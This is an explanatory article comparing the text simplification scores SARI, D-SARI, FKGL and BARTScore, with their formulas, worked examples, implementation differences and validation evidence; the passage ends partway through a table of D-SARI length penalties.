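# SARI, D-SARI, FKGL and BARTScore: what each text simplification score measures, and where they disagree about language models

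## The task and the texts that the four scores compare

Text simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to read while keeping its meaning. It helps language learners, children, non-specialists, and people with conditions such as aphasia, dyslexia or autism. Early programs replaced difficult words with easier ones and rearranged syntax. Later programs used machine translation methods, and more recently researchers have instructed large language models to simplify texts. Perstin, Färber and colleagues (2026) describe this history in *Example-Guided Prompting for Document-Level Text Simplification*.

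Researchers can compare text simplification programs by asking people to judge the results or by computing a score. Published comparisons often report four scores together: SARI, D-SARI, FKGL and BARTScore. FKGL dates from 1975, SARI from 2016 and the other two from 2021, and the older scores are still used. Perstin and colleagues report SARI and FKGL, while *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions* (2026) applies D-SARI and FKGL to entries in a public list of software security flaws. The model that does best on one score does not always do best on another, even on the same texts. Many of the models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are evidence about how the scores behave but a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

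### Rewriting a sentence

*ASSET* (Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues, 2020) includes several human rewrites of the sentence "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching." One person, told to change only difficult words, replaced "chiefly" with "mainly" and "settled" with "rooted", which fits less well. Another, who could only split the sentence, wrote one sentence about settling in London and another about teaching. A third had no such limits and wrote, "He lived in London. He was a teacher." That version replaces words, splits the sentence and deletes "chiefly" and "practical". The other common operation is reordering, as when "Their eyes are quite small" becomes "They have small eyes" and the adjective moves in front of its noun.

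People tend to mix these operations when they are free to choose. In the ASSET test set, about 20% of the human rewrites split the sentence, 28% reorder words, and 31% cut the text to less than three quarters of its length in characters, while only 0.4% leave it unchanged.

Simplifying a text can also make it longer. *Med-EASi* (Basu, Vasu and colleagues, 2023) studies short medical texts, where a term often has no easy synonym and the reader needs an explanation. The paper uses "elaboration" for adding a definition or other extra information, usually while keeping the original term, as when "CT" becomes "Computed tomography (CT)". Insertion, by contrast, adds words for style or to correct an error, without explaining anything. The paper's training set contains 2,044 replacements, 905 deletions, 512 insertions and 445 elaborations. The paper also notes that an elaboration can be broken down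 into words kept, deleted and inserted. A program that compares strings of words detects only these three operations, so it can't distinguish a helpful definition from a pointless addition unless another text shows which one a human editor would have written.

### Documents, sentences and summaries

For a long time, most research on simplification dealt with single sentences. *Document-Level Text Simplification* (Sun, Jin and Wan, 2021) formally defined the task for whole documents. The input is a document of *n* sentences, and the output is a document of *m* sentences, where *m* need not equal *n*. The output must keep the primary meaning of the original and be easier to understand. Only unimportant information may be left out, and the definition leaves it to human judgement to decide what is important.

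Sun and colleagues list six operations that involve more than the wording of one sentence: joining sentences, splitting them, deleting them, reordering them, adding new ones, and resolving anaphora, which means replacing a pronoun with a name when the word it referred to is gone. They illustrate the last with a two-sentence text about Winston Churchill. The first sentence describes him as a politician and statesman, and the second begins with "He" and reports his Nobel Prize. An editor who drops the first sentence has to write "Winston Churchill" in the second, or the reader will not know who won. A program that simplifies each sentence separately cannot detect this problem. It also cannot delete a sentence because it matters too little to the whole text. Deletion was the most common of the six operations in 100 pairs of encyclopedia articles that Sun and colleagues had workers examine, making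 up nearly half of all the operations found.

Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2024) report in *Evaluating Document Simplification* that early systems simplified documents one sentence at a time, and that the result often lost coherence. *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for treating the whole document as the unit.

Document simplification can look like summarization because it involves so much deletion, but it should also make the remaining material easier to read. A summary only needs to be short and cover the main points, even if its sentences are dense. Sun and colleagues compare a summary and a simplification of the same article about firefighters, both much shorter than the original. The summary describes the fire engine, its equipment and the injured people in one sentence of 35 words, while the simplification covers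 the same content in two sentences of 14 and 13 words. Language models can confuse the two tasks, so in *Redefining Simplicity*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to produce a parallel version of the text and not a brief summary. The warning has some basis, since *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) cites reports that models delete heavily and lose information when prompted directly.

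### Source, output and reference

Each score uses up to three texts. The **source** is the original, harder text. The **output** is a system's simplification of it. A **reference** is a person's simplification of the same source, used as the standard of comparison.

A reference is one good answer among many. Sun and colleagues' guide for their human raters includes two very different rewrites of an article on the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, and gives both the top overall mark. An output that resembled the first could share few phrases with the second. *SimpCue* (2026) advises caution with reference-based scores for this reason. Using several references for each source reduces the problem, but people rarely have the money or patience to write more than one for a long document.

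Four collections supply most of the sources and references that matter here:

- **Newsela** consists of 1,130 news articles, each of which editors at the company of that name rewrote at four easier levels for school classes. Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles, in *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research*, introduced it to the field in 2015, and researchers need a licence to use it.
- **ASSET** has 2,359 sentences from English Wikipedia with ten human simplifications of each. The test set is 359 of those sentences.
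- **Med-EASi** has 1,979 pairs of short medical texts, one version for experts and one for lay readers, in which medical experts and crowd-workers marked the replacements, deletions, insertions and elaborations.
- **D-Wikipedia** pairs the opening sections of 143,546 English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in easier language. Sun and colleagues left out any pair with a text of more than 1,000 words.

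Each of the four rewrites of a Newsela article is meant for readers at a different level, so a researcher has to decide which level an output should match. ASSET doesn't require this choice because its ten references are interchangeable.

### Counting what two texts share

SARI and D-SARI compare texts by their n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, "London" is a 1-gram and "lived in London" is a 3-gram. SARI uses runs of one to four words.

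Suppose a system turns the sentence about the London teacher into "He lived in London and taught", and the reference is "He lived in London. He was a teacher." Ignoring punctuation, the output has six words and the reference has eight. Four words match: "he", "lived", "in" and "London". "He" counts only once because it appears only once in the output.

Precision is the share of what the system did that was right, here 4/6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of what was right that the system did, here 4/8, or 0.50. A very short output can have high precision because it risks little, and a very long one can have high recall because it includes nearly everything. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

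F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

For 2-grams, the output has five and the reference seven, and three match ("he lived", "lived in", "in London"). Precision falls to 0.60, recall to 0.43 and F1 to 0.50. Longer n-grams are harder to match because the words must be in the same order. "Taught" matches nothing at any length, although it means much the same as "was a teacher". SARI counts matches this way separately for added, kept and deleted n-grams, which also requires the source text.

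### Simplicity, meaning and fluency

People usually rate simplifications on three qualities. Alva-Manchego and colleagues asked raters how much they agreed, from 0 to 100, that the new sentence is easier to understand than the original, that it adequately expresses the original's meaning, and that it is fluent and free of grammatical errors. The statement about meaning is fairly lenient because it allows the least important information to be lost.

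*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) distinguishes two stricter notions of preserved meaning. Adequacy requires that the output keeps the whole message without adding to it or distorting it. Factuality requires only that every statement in the output follows from the source, so an output that drops half of an article can be factual but inadequate. Neither fits simplification exactly, because some loss is allowed and a useful explanation may contain facts that the source takes for granted.

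The raters' guide by Sun and colleagues shows that a rewrite can score well on one quality and badly on another. It has five-point scales for simplicity of words, simplicity of sentence structure, meaning and grammar. One sample rewrite of the Fields Medal article repeats the important sentences almost unchanged, and gets 5 for meaning and grammar but 1 on both simplicity scales. Another uses short, easy sentences full of mistakes, and gets 5 on both simplicity scales but 1 for grammar. A third is written correctly but devotes its space to side issues, such as the theft of a winner's medal, and gets 2 for meaning. None of the three gets more than 2 overall.

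Some of this conflict comes from the task itself. An exact copy of a text keeps all of its meaning but is no simpler, and most changes to it lose some of that meaning. This happens even when professional editors do the simplifying. Xu and colleagues reproduce a Newsela passage on reading skills as an example. In the grade 12 version, "slightly more" fourth-graders read proficiently than a decade ago and "only a third" read well. In the grade 3 version, the children "are better readers" and "few of them" read well. The easier text is still true to the story, but a reader can no longer tell how small the improvement was or how many children still don't read well.

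Simplification can also reduce fluency. Basu and colleagues show an output of their own system about a patient who, according to the source, "suffered from partially collapsed lungs twice" and had pneumonia four to five times a year. The output is shorter, but it omits "she", which leaves the sentence without a subject, and "partially", which makes the illness sound worse. It also says the pneumonia came "four or five", without mentioning times or years.

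A single number for overall quality hides such trade-offs, and Cripwell and colleagues object to SARI for this reason, because it merges simplicity and meaning. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) notes that surveys of the field recommend using several measures together. One way to check whether a set of measures covers all three qualities is to compare each measure's scores with human ratings. Spearman correlation does this by ranking the same outputs once by score and once by rating, and expressing the agreement between the two rankings as a number from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means the same order, -1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean that one ranking hardly helps to predict the other.

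### The four scores side by side

| Score | Texts it needs | Range | Better | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | Source, output and one or more references | 0 to 100 | Higher | Whether wording that no reference contains is just as good |
| D-SARI | Source, output and reference | 0 to 100 | Higher | The same, and whether an output longer or shorter than the reference might suit the reader equally well |
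| FKGL | Output alone | A US school grade, from -3.4 with no upper limit | Lower | Meaning, grammar, and whether short words are also familiar ones |
| BARTScore | Two texts that the user chooses | 0 downwards, with no lower limit | Closer to zero | Whether the output is easier than the source, and anything in a text outside the chosen pair |

D-SARI is SARI with penalties for a document whose length or number of sentences differs from the reference's. FKGL, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, depends only on sentence length and the number of syllables per word. The lowest possible score is -3.4, for a text in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word. FKGL doesn't use the source or the reference, so a researcher can compute it for any text, but an output about the wrong subject can get an excellent score. Cripwell and colleagues add that under FKGL a simpler text always counts as better,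 which doesn't suit a collection like Newsela, where an output for grade 7 can be too simple.

BARTScore uses BART, a language model that takes in one text and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of another. The score is the average logarithm of those probabilities. Yuan and colleagues describe four ways to use it: from source to output, from reference to output, from output to reference, and the average of the last two. The first concerns faithfulness to the original and the others concern agreement with a human rewrite, so two studies can use "BARTScore" to mean different things, even for the same output.

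## SARI: scoring added, kept and deleted words

### Why SARI uses the source

Xu, Napoles and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification*, adapted a translation program to simplify English. The program chose its wording using numerical weights, which the researchers set by trying many values and keeping the ones whose outputs scored best. Earlier work had used BLEU, a machine translation score from 2002, for this step. BLEU measures how many of an output's n-grams occur in at least one reference, and lowers the result if the output is too short.

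When optimized for BLEU, the program left every sentence unchanged. These copies scored 99.05 out of 100, while the matching sentences from Simple English Wikipedia scored only 66.75. Copying the source can't score this well in translation, where the source is in another language. But people who simplify a sentence keep most of its words, so with eight references per sentence, nearly every n-gram of the source appears in at least one of them. Adding references makes the problem worse, because each new one may contain source n-grams that the others lack.

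Xu and colleagues therefore designed SARI ("system output against references and against the input sentence"), which compares the output with the source as well as the references and rewards changes that human editors also made. The unchanged sentences scored 26.05 on SARI, Simple English Wikipedia 38.42, and rewrites by paid crowd-workers 43.71. The score also had to be fast, because tuning requires scoring hundreds of thousands of candidate sentences. SARI took about 0.16 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 0.13 for BLEU.

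### The formulas

SARI sorts n-grams into three groups. An added n-gram is in the output but not in the source, a kept one is in both, and a deleted one is in the source but not in the output. SARI then uses the references to measure how many of these choices a human editor also made.

Let *S* be the source and *O* the output, and let *w(g)* be the share of references that contain the n-gram *g*. A word found in two of three references has a *w* of 2/3. If no n-gram occurs twice in the same text, the formulas for runs of one length are:

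precision(add) = n-grams in *O* and in at least one reference, but not in *S* / n-grams in *O* but not in *S*

recall(add) = the same number / n-grams in at least one reference but not in *S*

precision(keep) = sum of *w(g)* over n-grams in both *S* and *O* / number of n-grams in both *S* and *O*

recall(keep) = the same sum / sum of *w(g)* over all n-grams in *S*

precision(delete) = sum of 1 − *w(g)* over n-grams in *S* but not in *O* / number of n-grams in *S* but not in *O*

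(The paper prints the denominator of recall(add) as a sum over the output's n-grams only, which would make this recall 1 whenever anything matched. The code that Xu released uses all the references' n-grams, as the formula above does.)

An addition earns full credit if at least one reference contains it. Credit for keeping or deleting words depends on how many of the editors who wrote the references did the same. If a fraction *w(g)* of the editors kept a source n-gram, the system earns *w(g)* for keeping it and 1 − *w(g)* for deleting it. For example, if one editor in three kept a word, the system earns 1/3 for keeping it and 2/3 for deleting it.

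SARI scores deletion on precision, without recall. Xu and colleagues' reason is that deleting too much hurts readability far more than deleting too little. If the editors removed ten words and a system deletes only one of them, it still gets full marks for deletion, but the nine words it kept lower its precision for keeping.

The last step combines the four run lengths and the three operations. For each operation, SARI takes the mean precision and the mean recall over runs of one to four words, and then computes F1 from those two means:

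SARI = (F1(add) + F1(keep) + precision(delete)) / 3

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

### A worked example

Xu and colleagues illustrate the score with the source "About 95 species are currently accepted" and three references:

- "About 95 species are currently known", which replaces only the last word
- "About 95 species are now accepted", which replaces only "currently"
- "95 species are now accepted", which makes the same replacement and drops "about"

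Suppose a system outputs "About 95 species are now agreed". All of these sentences end in a full stop, which counts as a separate word.

For single words, the output adds "now" and "agreed". Only "now" occurs in a reference, so precision is 1/2. The references add two words between them, "known" and "now", so recall is also 1/2, and F1 is 0.5.

The output keeps "about", "95", "species", "are" and the full stop. Two of the three references contain "about", and all three contain the other four. Precision is (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.933. Recall also counts the words that the output dropped but some references kept, which are "currently", with a weight of 1/3, and "accepted", with a weight of 2/3. Recall is therefore 4.67 / 5.67 = 0.824, and F1 is 0.875.

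The output deletes "currently" and "accepted". Two of the three editors dropped "currently", so that deletion scores 2/3. One dropped "accepted", so that deletion scores 1/3. Precision is the average of the two scores, (2/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.5.

The same steps for longer runs give these values:

| Run length | Add: precision | Add: recall | Keep: precision | Keep: recall | Delete: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
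| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.933 | 0.824 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.889 | 0.727 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.288 | 0.831 | 0.763 | 0.736 |

F1 for addition is 0.325 and for keeping 0.795. With 0.736 for deletion, SARI comes to 0.619.

Deletion precision rises with run length even though the system deleted only two words. Deleting a word also removes several longer runs that contain it, such as "are currently accepted". No reference contains that run, so removing it earns full credit. The addition score falls with run length because no run containing "agreed" matches a reference, so the only added runs that match are those ending in "now".

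The paper prints 0.7594 for this output, 0.5890 for a third toy output, "About 95 species are currently agreed", and 0.2683 for the garbled "About 95 you now get in". Only the last figure agrees with the code. Xu's *SARI.py* includes the same three test sentences, and working through it by hand gives 0.589 for "now agreed" and 0.507 for "currently agreed". The code gives 0.759 when the second reference, "About 95 species are now accepted", is scored as the output. The most likely explanation is that the printed figures belong to an earlier set of examples. Both sets of scores rank the three outputs in the same order, which supports the paper's point about BLEU. BLEU gives "now agreed" and "currently agreed" the same 0.6435 because each differs from some reference by one word.

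### Different code, different scores

For "now agreed", the printed formulas give 0.619 and the released code gives 0.589, for two reasons. Most of the gap comes from the recall for keeping, where the code counts every n-gram equally, however many references contain it. "Currently" therefore counts as much as "species" among the words the output should have kept, though only one editor kept "currently". The code also computes F1 for each n-gram length and then averages the four values, whereas the formulas average precision and recall first, but this changes almost nothing in this example.

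Many researchers compute SARI with other programs, including one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and evaluation software. According to Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SARI*, its program differs from the original in two ways. It corrects an "alleged bug" in the score for keeping, which is the unequal treatment of recall just described, and it defines zero divided by zero as 1 instead of 0.

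The second change sounds like a technicality, but it matters whenever a system leaves a sentence unchanged. Such an output deletes nothing, so its deletion precision is zero correct deletions out of zero. In the original code that counts as 0, and in Hugging Face's code as 1, which is full marks. Addition has the same problem in principle, but there the recall is 0 if the references added anything, and F1 stays at 0. Deletion has no recall to hold it down. The effect on the toy example, worked by hand from both programs, is large:

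| Output | *SARI.py* | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 95 species are currently accepted (unchanged) | 0.219 | 0.552 |
| About 95 you now get in | 0.268 | 0.270 |
| About 95 species are currently agreed | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| About 95 species are now agreed | 0.589 | 0.617 |
| About 95 species are now accepted (second reference) | 0.759 | 0.783 |

SARI was designed to rank the unchanged sentence last. The original code does this, but Hugging Face's code scores it above two of the other outputs.

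One argument for the change, however, is that a human editor sometimes leaves a sentence alone because it is already easy enough, and a system that does the same has made no mistake. Hugging Face's code gives that output 100, while the original gives it 33.3 because the scores for addition and deletion are both 0. A user of another program reported a related problem in a GitHub discussion, *potential issue with SARI n-gram add-score*. If the only reference shortens a sentence without introducing any new word, an output identical to that reference gets 75 for addition. The output has new two-, three- and four-word sequences where words were removed, and these all match the reference, but it has no new single words, and zero out of zero counts as 0.

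The program in that discussion was EASSE, a package that collects several simplification scores. In *EASSE*, Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues (2019) compute F1 for all three operations. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper specifies precision alone for deletion, but they follow a second program from the original researchers, written in Java, which scores a whole test set at once and uses F1 throughout. For single words in the toy example, this raises the deletion score from 0.50 to 0.60, because the output made most of the deletions the editors wanted. An unchanged copy gets 0 for deletion under this rule.

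Both definitions are in use. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) and *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) describe SARI as the average of three F1 scores, while Hugging Face describes it as the average of two F1 scores and a precision score. All three cite the same 2016 paper.

Programs also differ in how they divide a text into words. *SARI.py* lowercases the text and splits it at spaces, so its input must already have a space before each full stop. Otherwise it counts "accepted." and "accepted" as different words. According to the documentation of *EASSE*, the Java program adjusted the punctuation of the output and the references but not the source, so it counted additions and deletions that no system had made. It also silently corrupted the counts when the test set was too large. EASSE processes the source, output and references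 in the same way.

These details can change which system wins. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, describe a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. They scored 16 sets of outputs with both the original code and Hugging Face's, using the same four references per abstract. MasonNLP_3 rose from tenth place with the original code (38.38) to first with Hugging Face's (50.89), while BoschAI_1 fell from first (44.69) to seventh (49.03). MasonNLP_3 also had the highest BLEU score of the 16. That would fit a system that leaves many sentences unchanged, and the rule about zero divided by zero probably explains its rise. The organisers based their official results on the original code because, as far as they knew, nobody had shown that any other version agrees with human judgements.

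SARI scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same program and settings. *GRS* (2022), a study of sentence simplification, collected the outputs of earlier systems, partly by writing to the people who built them, and rescored them with EASSE. It copied a published score only where the other paper had also used EASSE.

### How high scores go in practice

Most published SARI scores lie in a narrow part of the range from 0 to 100. On the ASSET test set, *GRS* reports 20.73 for an unchanged copy of the source. This is the average of the copy's scores of 0 for addition, 0 for deletion and 62.20 for keeping. Under Hugging Face's rule, the deletion score would be 100 and the average would be roughly 54.

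Human rewrites score lower than that on average. *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021) reports an average of 44.89 for the human rewrites in ASSET, with 10.17 for addition, 65.73 for keeping and 58.76 for deletion. The addition score is low because people who simplify the same sentence rarely choose the same new words. Recall lowers it further because it compares an output with all the words added by any of the editors, and no single rewrite can contain them all. This is also why the second reference in the toy example scores only 0.759 although it matches a reference exactly. An output that makes the editors' most common choices can outscore a typical human rewrite.

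Good additions are so rare that most of a SARI score comes from keeping and deleting. The final system in *Text Simplification by Tagging* scored 43.21 on ASSET, less than two points below the human average, with 8.04 for addition, 57.35 for keeping and 64.25 for deletion. It kept fewer of the right words than the human editors did, but its higher deletion score made up for most of that. The total doesn't show this difference, so papers that report all three parts are more informative.

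A crude method can exploit the same weakness. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* includes a baseline that cuts off the last 20% of each sentence, and attributes its high SARI scores to the balance it strikes between keeping and deleting. *MUSS* (2020) reports scores for a similar baseline, and for unchanged copies, on the validation sets (texts set aside for use during development) of three collections. These include TurkCorpus, which Xu and colleagues made for their 2016 study and which has eight references per sentence.

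| Collection | Unchanged copy | Truncated copy |
|---|---|---|
| TurkCorpus | 26.96 | 32.90 |
| ASSET | 22.53 | 29.95 |
| Newsela | 12.00 | 24.64 |

Truncation adds between 6 and 13 points without making the text easier to understand, and it often leaves an unfinished sentence. In the toy example, removing the last word and full stop from the source sentence leaves "About 95 species are currently", which scores 0.486 in *SARI.py*. This is more than twice the score of the complete source sentence and close to the 0.507 of "About 95 species are currently agreed".

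The table also shows that an unchanged copy of the source scores differently from one collection to another. TurkCorpus's editors only replaced words and phrases, so a copy still has much in common with their versions. Newsela's editors rewrote far more, and a copy scores less than half as much there. A system with a SARI of 35 scores 8 points more than a copy on TurkCorpus but 23 points more on Newsela.

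### The 2016 validation

Xu and colleagues tested whether SARI agrees with people by asking five raters to judge each output. For meaning and grammar, the raters used five-point scales. For simplicity, they counted the successful replacements of words or phrases in the output, which the paper calls simplicity gain. The researchers preferred a count because source sentences differ so much in difficulty to begin with, and because a rating would punish errors that the scales for meaning and grammar already cover. They then computed Spearman correlations between the human judgements and several automatic scores, sentence by sentence:

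| Score | Simplicity gain | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARI, eight references | 0.343 | 0.397 | 0.342 |
| FKBLEU, eight references | 0.235 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.147 | 0.136 | About 0 |
| BLEU, eight references | 0.111 | 0.701 | 0.589 |

The paper also proposed FKBLEU, which combines BLEU with Flesch-Kincaid and never became popular. SARI correlates best with human judgments of simplicity, but a correlation of 0.343 still leaves most of the ranking unexplained. BLEU correlates much better with judgments of meaning and grammar, in large part because outputs with few changes preserve both and also match the references closely.

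The study also ranked whole systems, and the order was the same by SARI as by simplicity gain: crowd-workers first, then Simple English Wikipedia, the program tuned on SARI, the program tuned on FKBLEU, an older translation-based system, and the unchanged sentences last. A program tuned on SARI can be expected to score well on it, but the raters also counted more successful replacements in its outputs, 0.65 per sentence against 0.48 and 0.47 for the other programs.

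These results apply only to simplification by rewording. Xu and colleagues chose sentences whose Simple English counterparts had a similar length, and they told the eight crowd-workers to rewrite them without splitting them or losing any information. The raters then counted only replacements. ASSET's and Newsela's editors also split sentences and remove unimportant details.

Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2021), in *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification*, re-examined the 2016 data and found further limits. The correlations rest on 372 outputs from 93 sentences and four systems, three of which are variants of the same program. Most outputs had a simplicity gain below 1, so the raters often found no successful replacement. The raters also didn't agree well with one another. When Alva-Manchego and colleagues repeatedly compared one rater with the average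 of the others, the mean correlation was only 0.299. SARI's 0.343 looks better by comparison, since SARI matched the average judgement about as closely as a single rater did. But these judgements are too noisy to establish whether a score is good.

One of the four systems, the program tuned on BLEU, left every sentence unchanged, so about a quarter of the 372 outputs were copies of the source with a simplicity gain of zero. SARI gives copies low scores by design and BLEU gives them high ones, so part of SARI's advantage over BLEU probably comes from these sentences. The published correlations don't separately measure how well SARI distinguishes good rewrites from mediocre ones, which is a harder test.

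Alva-Manchego and colleagues also point out that the 2016 correlations are for single sentences, while papers that compare systems usually report the version of SARI that covers a whole test set. Xu and colleagues did not compute correlations for that version.

### What n-grams miss

In the toy example, "agreed" is an odd word choice and "recognised" would be a good one, but swapping them doesn't change the score because neither word occurs in the source or in any reference. "About 95 species are now recognised" scores 0.589, and so does "About 95 species are now rejected", which means the opposite of the source. SARI penalises all words outside the source and the references equally.

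SARI also has the opposite problem, giving credit for words that a system merely left in place. Alva-Manchego and colleagues compare two outputs from the 2016 study. In a long sentence about the city of Jeddah, the system made three replacements, including "main" for "principal" and "must" for "are required to". Raters gave it a simplicity gain of 1.83. In a sentence about a dark spot on Neptune, the system only changed "represent" to "be", and the gain was 1.25. SARI was 0.462 for the first and 0.587 for the second. The Neptune sentence scored higher because the system and the editors had both left most of it alone, and the words they shared count as correctly kept. Alva-Manchego and colleagues say they picked this pair to illustrate the problem, but they attribute SARI's modest overall correlation with simplicity gain to the same weakness, which is that the formulas treat a replacement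 as an unrelated deletion and addition.

SARI also depends on the number of references. *Simplify-This* (2026) attributes the relatively high SARI scores on ASSET to its multiple references, which give each output more chances to match. With a single reference, the score depends heavily on one editor's wording. In *SARI.py*, "About 95 species are now agreed" scores 0.478 if the only reference is the one that ends in "currently known", because "now" then counts as an error. It scores 0.722 against the second reference alone and 0.586 against the third alone. Newsela and D-Wikipedia usually have only one reference per output, so a low score there may just mean that the system made different choices from the editor.

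More references don't always bring SARI closer to human ratings, however. Alva-Manchego and colleagues collected new ratings of overall simplicity for 600 outputs, and computed SARI first with the ten references in ASSET and then with 22, adding those from two other collections. The Pearson correlation with the ratings, which compares the values themselves and not only their order, changed little, from 0.359 to 0.353. The extra references came from editors who had only replaced words or only split sentences, so some of these references may be less simple than ASSET's, but an output still earns credit for matching them.

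SARI also ignores where an n-gram appears in the text. This seldom matters within one sentence, because n-grams of three or four words capture most of the word order. It is one difficulty with applying unmodified SARI to whole documents, where a word that a system adds to the first paragraph can match a reference that uses it in the last.

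## D-SARI: penalties for length and number of sentences

Sun and colleagues tried SARI on whole articles by treating each article as one long sentence. Some very poor outputs got high scores, so the team added penalties to SARI's three parts and called the result D-SARI.

### Three faults of SARI on whole articles

Their example is an article about Marengo, a town in Iowa. The source has three sentences and 55 tokens, with each punctuation mark counted as a token. It covers the town's location, its history as the county seat, and its population in 2010 and 2000. The reference has 17 tokens in two sentences: "Marengo is a city in Iowa in the US" and "The population was 2,528 in 2010". Sun and colleagues compare four outputs:

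- a fragment of 8 tokens: "in the US. 2,528 in 2010."
- a near-copy of 44 tokens, which simplifies the first sentence and leaves almost everything else as it was
- a repetitive version of 31 tokens in five short sentences, two of which begin "Marengo is a town in"
- a good rewrite of 18 tokens: "Marengo is a town in Iowa, United States", followed by a sentence that opens with "In 2010" and gives the population

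They computed SARI with Xu's original code:

| Output | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | 23.74 | 88.18 | 50.80 | 54.24 |
| Near-copy | 33.68 | 98.08 | 62.95 | 64.90 |
| Repetitive version | 67.63 | 96.44 | 36.33 | 66.80 |
| Good rewrite | 51.39 | 91.25 | 7.14 | 49.93 |

The good rewrite ranks last, mostly because of its addition score. All its words occur in the source, so only new combinations of words can raise that score. In a hand calculation from the code, just two of these match the reference, "in Iowa" and "in 2010". The fragment scores 50.80 for addition because it contains "US", which the source lacks, and because "in the US" and "2,528 in 2010" also match. Sun and colleagues argue that a few well-chosen new words matter little if the output is too short to convey the article's meaning.

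The near-copy has the highest deletion score of the four, although it keeps most of what the editor removed, because SARI scores deletion on precision alone. The near-copy drops 13 different words and punctuation marks, and the code counts only "Iowa" as a mistake. Even this deletion was reasonable, since "Iowa" occurs twice in the source and once in both the near-copy and the reference.

The repetitive version has the highest score for keeping. Xu's code counts a kept n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the source, so the second "Marengo is a town in" neither raises nor lowers the score. For addition, the code only checks whether a new n-gram is present, so repeating it makes no difference either. Repetition therefore barely affects a system's score, apart from the effect of any odd word sequences where the repeated passages meet.

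### The penalties

D-SARI has one penalty for short outputs, one for long outputs, and one for outputs with a different number of sentences than the reference. Let *I*, *O* and *R* be the number of tokens in the source, output and reference, and *O_S* and *R_S* the number of sentences in the output and reference.

LP1 = 1 if *O* ≥ *R*, and exp((*O* − *R*) / *O*) if *O* < *R*

LP2 = 1 if *O* ≤ *R*, and exp((*R* − *O*) / max(*I* − *R*, 1)) if *O* > *R*

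SLP = exp(−|*R_S* − *O_S*| / max(*R_S*, *O_S*))

Each penalty is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies one or two of SARI's parts:

D(keep) = F1(keep) × LP2 × SLP

D(delete) = precision(delete) × LP2

D(add) = F1(add) × LP1

D-SARI = (D(keep) + D(delete) + D(add)) / 3

LP1 penalizes outputs that are too short, like the fragment, and LP2 penalizes outputs that are too long, like the near-copy. D-SARI applies both LP2 and SLP to the keep score because a system that repeats itself usually produces too many words and too many sentences. Sun and colleagues took the idea of a length penalty from BLEU, and LP1 is the same as BLEU's penalty for short translations. BLEU has no separate penalty for long ones.

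For the fragment, LP1 = exp((8 − 17) / 8) = exp(−9/8) = 0.32, which lowers its addition score from 50.80 to 16.49. For the near-copy, LP2 = exp((17 − 44) / (55 − 17)) = exp(−27/38) = 0.49. The near-copy also has three sentences where the reference has two, so SLP = exp(−1/3) = 0.72, and its score for keeping falls to 33.68 × 0.49 × 0.72 = 11.86. The same steps give the other values:

| Output | LP1 | LP2 | SLP | D(keep) | D(delete) | D(add) | D-SARI |
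|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 23.74 | 88.18 | 16.49 | 42.80 |
| Near-copy | 1 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 11.86 | 48.19 | 62.95 | 41.00 |
| Repetitive version | 1 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.68 | 66.72 | 36.33 | 42.91 |
| Good rewrite | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 50.06 | 88.88 | 7.14 | 48.69 |

The good rewrite now comes first, although its score dropped from 49.93 to 48.69. The other three lost between 11 and 24 points and ended up within two points of one another. Their order is hard to defend, since the fragment, which doesn't name the town, scores higher than the near-copy, which a patient reader could follow. Sun and colleagues chose these outputs to show the faults they then corrected, so the example illustrates the design but is weak evidence that D-SARI works on real outputs.

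### Short outputs lose less than long ones

No penalty can exceed 1, so D-SARI can never be higher than SARI, as long as the same program computes SARI's three parts for both. The two scores are equal if the output matches the reference in both length and number of sentences. Otherwise, the difference between them is how much the penalties lowered the score.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on whether the output is too short or too long. LP1 falls quickly for short outputs, to 0.37 for one half as long as the reference and 0.05 for one a quarter as long. But it only affects the addition score, which is usually the lowest of the three and counts for a third of the total. If a system scores 15 for addition, LP1 can lower its total by at most 5 points. SLP may also reduce a short output's score for keeping, but neither penalty reduces its score for deletion. The fragment keeps its full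 88.18 for deletion, although its main fault is that it deleted too much. SARI itself somewhat lowers the scores of such outputs, because they have low recall for keeping.

A long output loses on keeping and deletion, which supply most of the total. How much it loses depends on the difference in length between the source and the reference. The following values are for a reference of 100 tokens:

| Output length | LP1 | LP2, source of 200 tokens | LP2, source of 110 tokens | LP2, source of 100 tokens or fewer |
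|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
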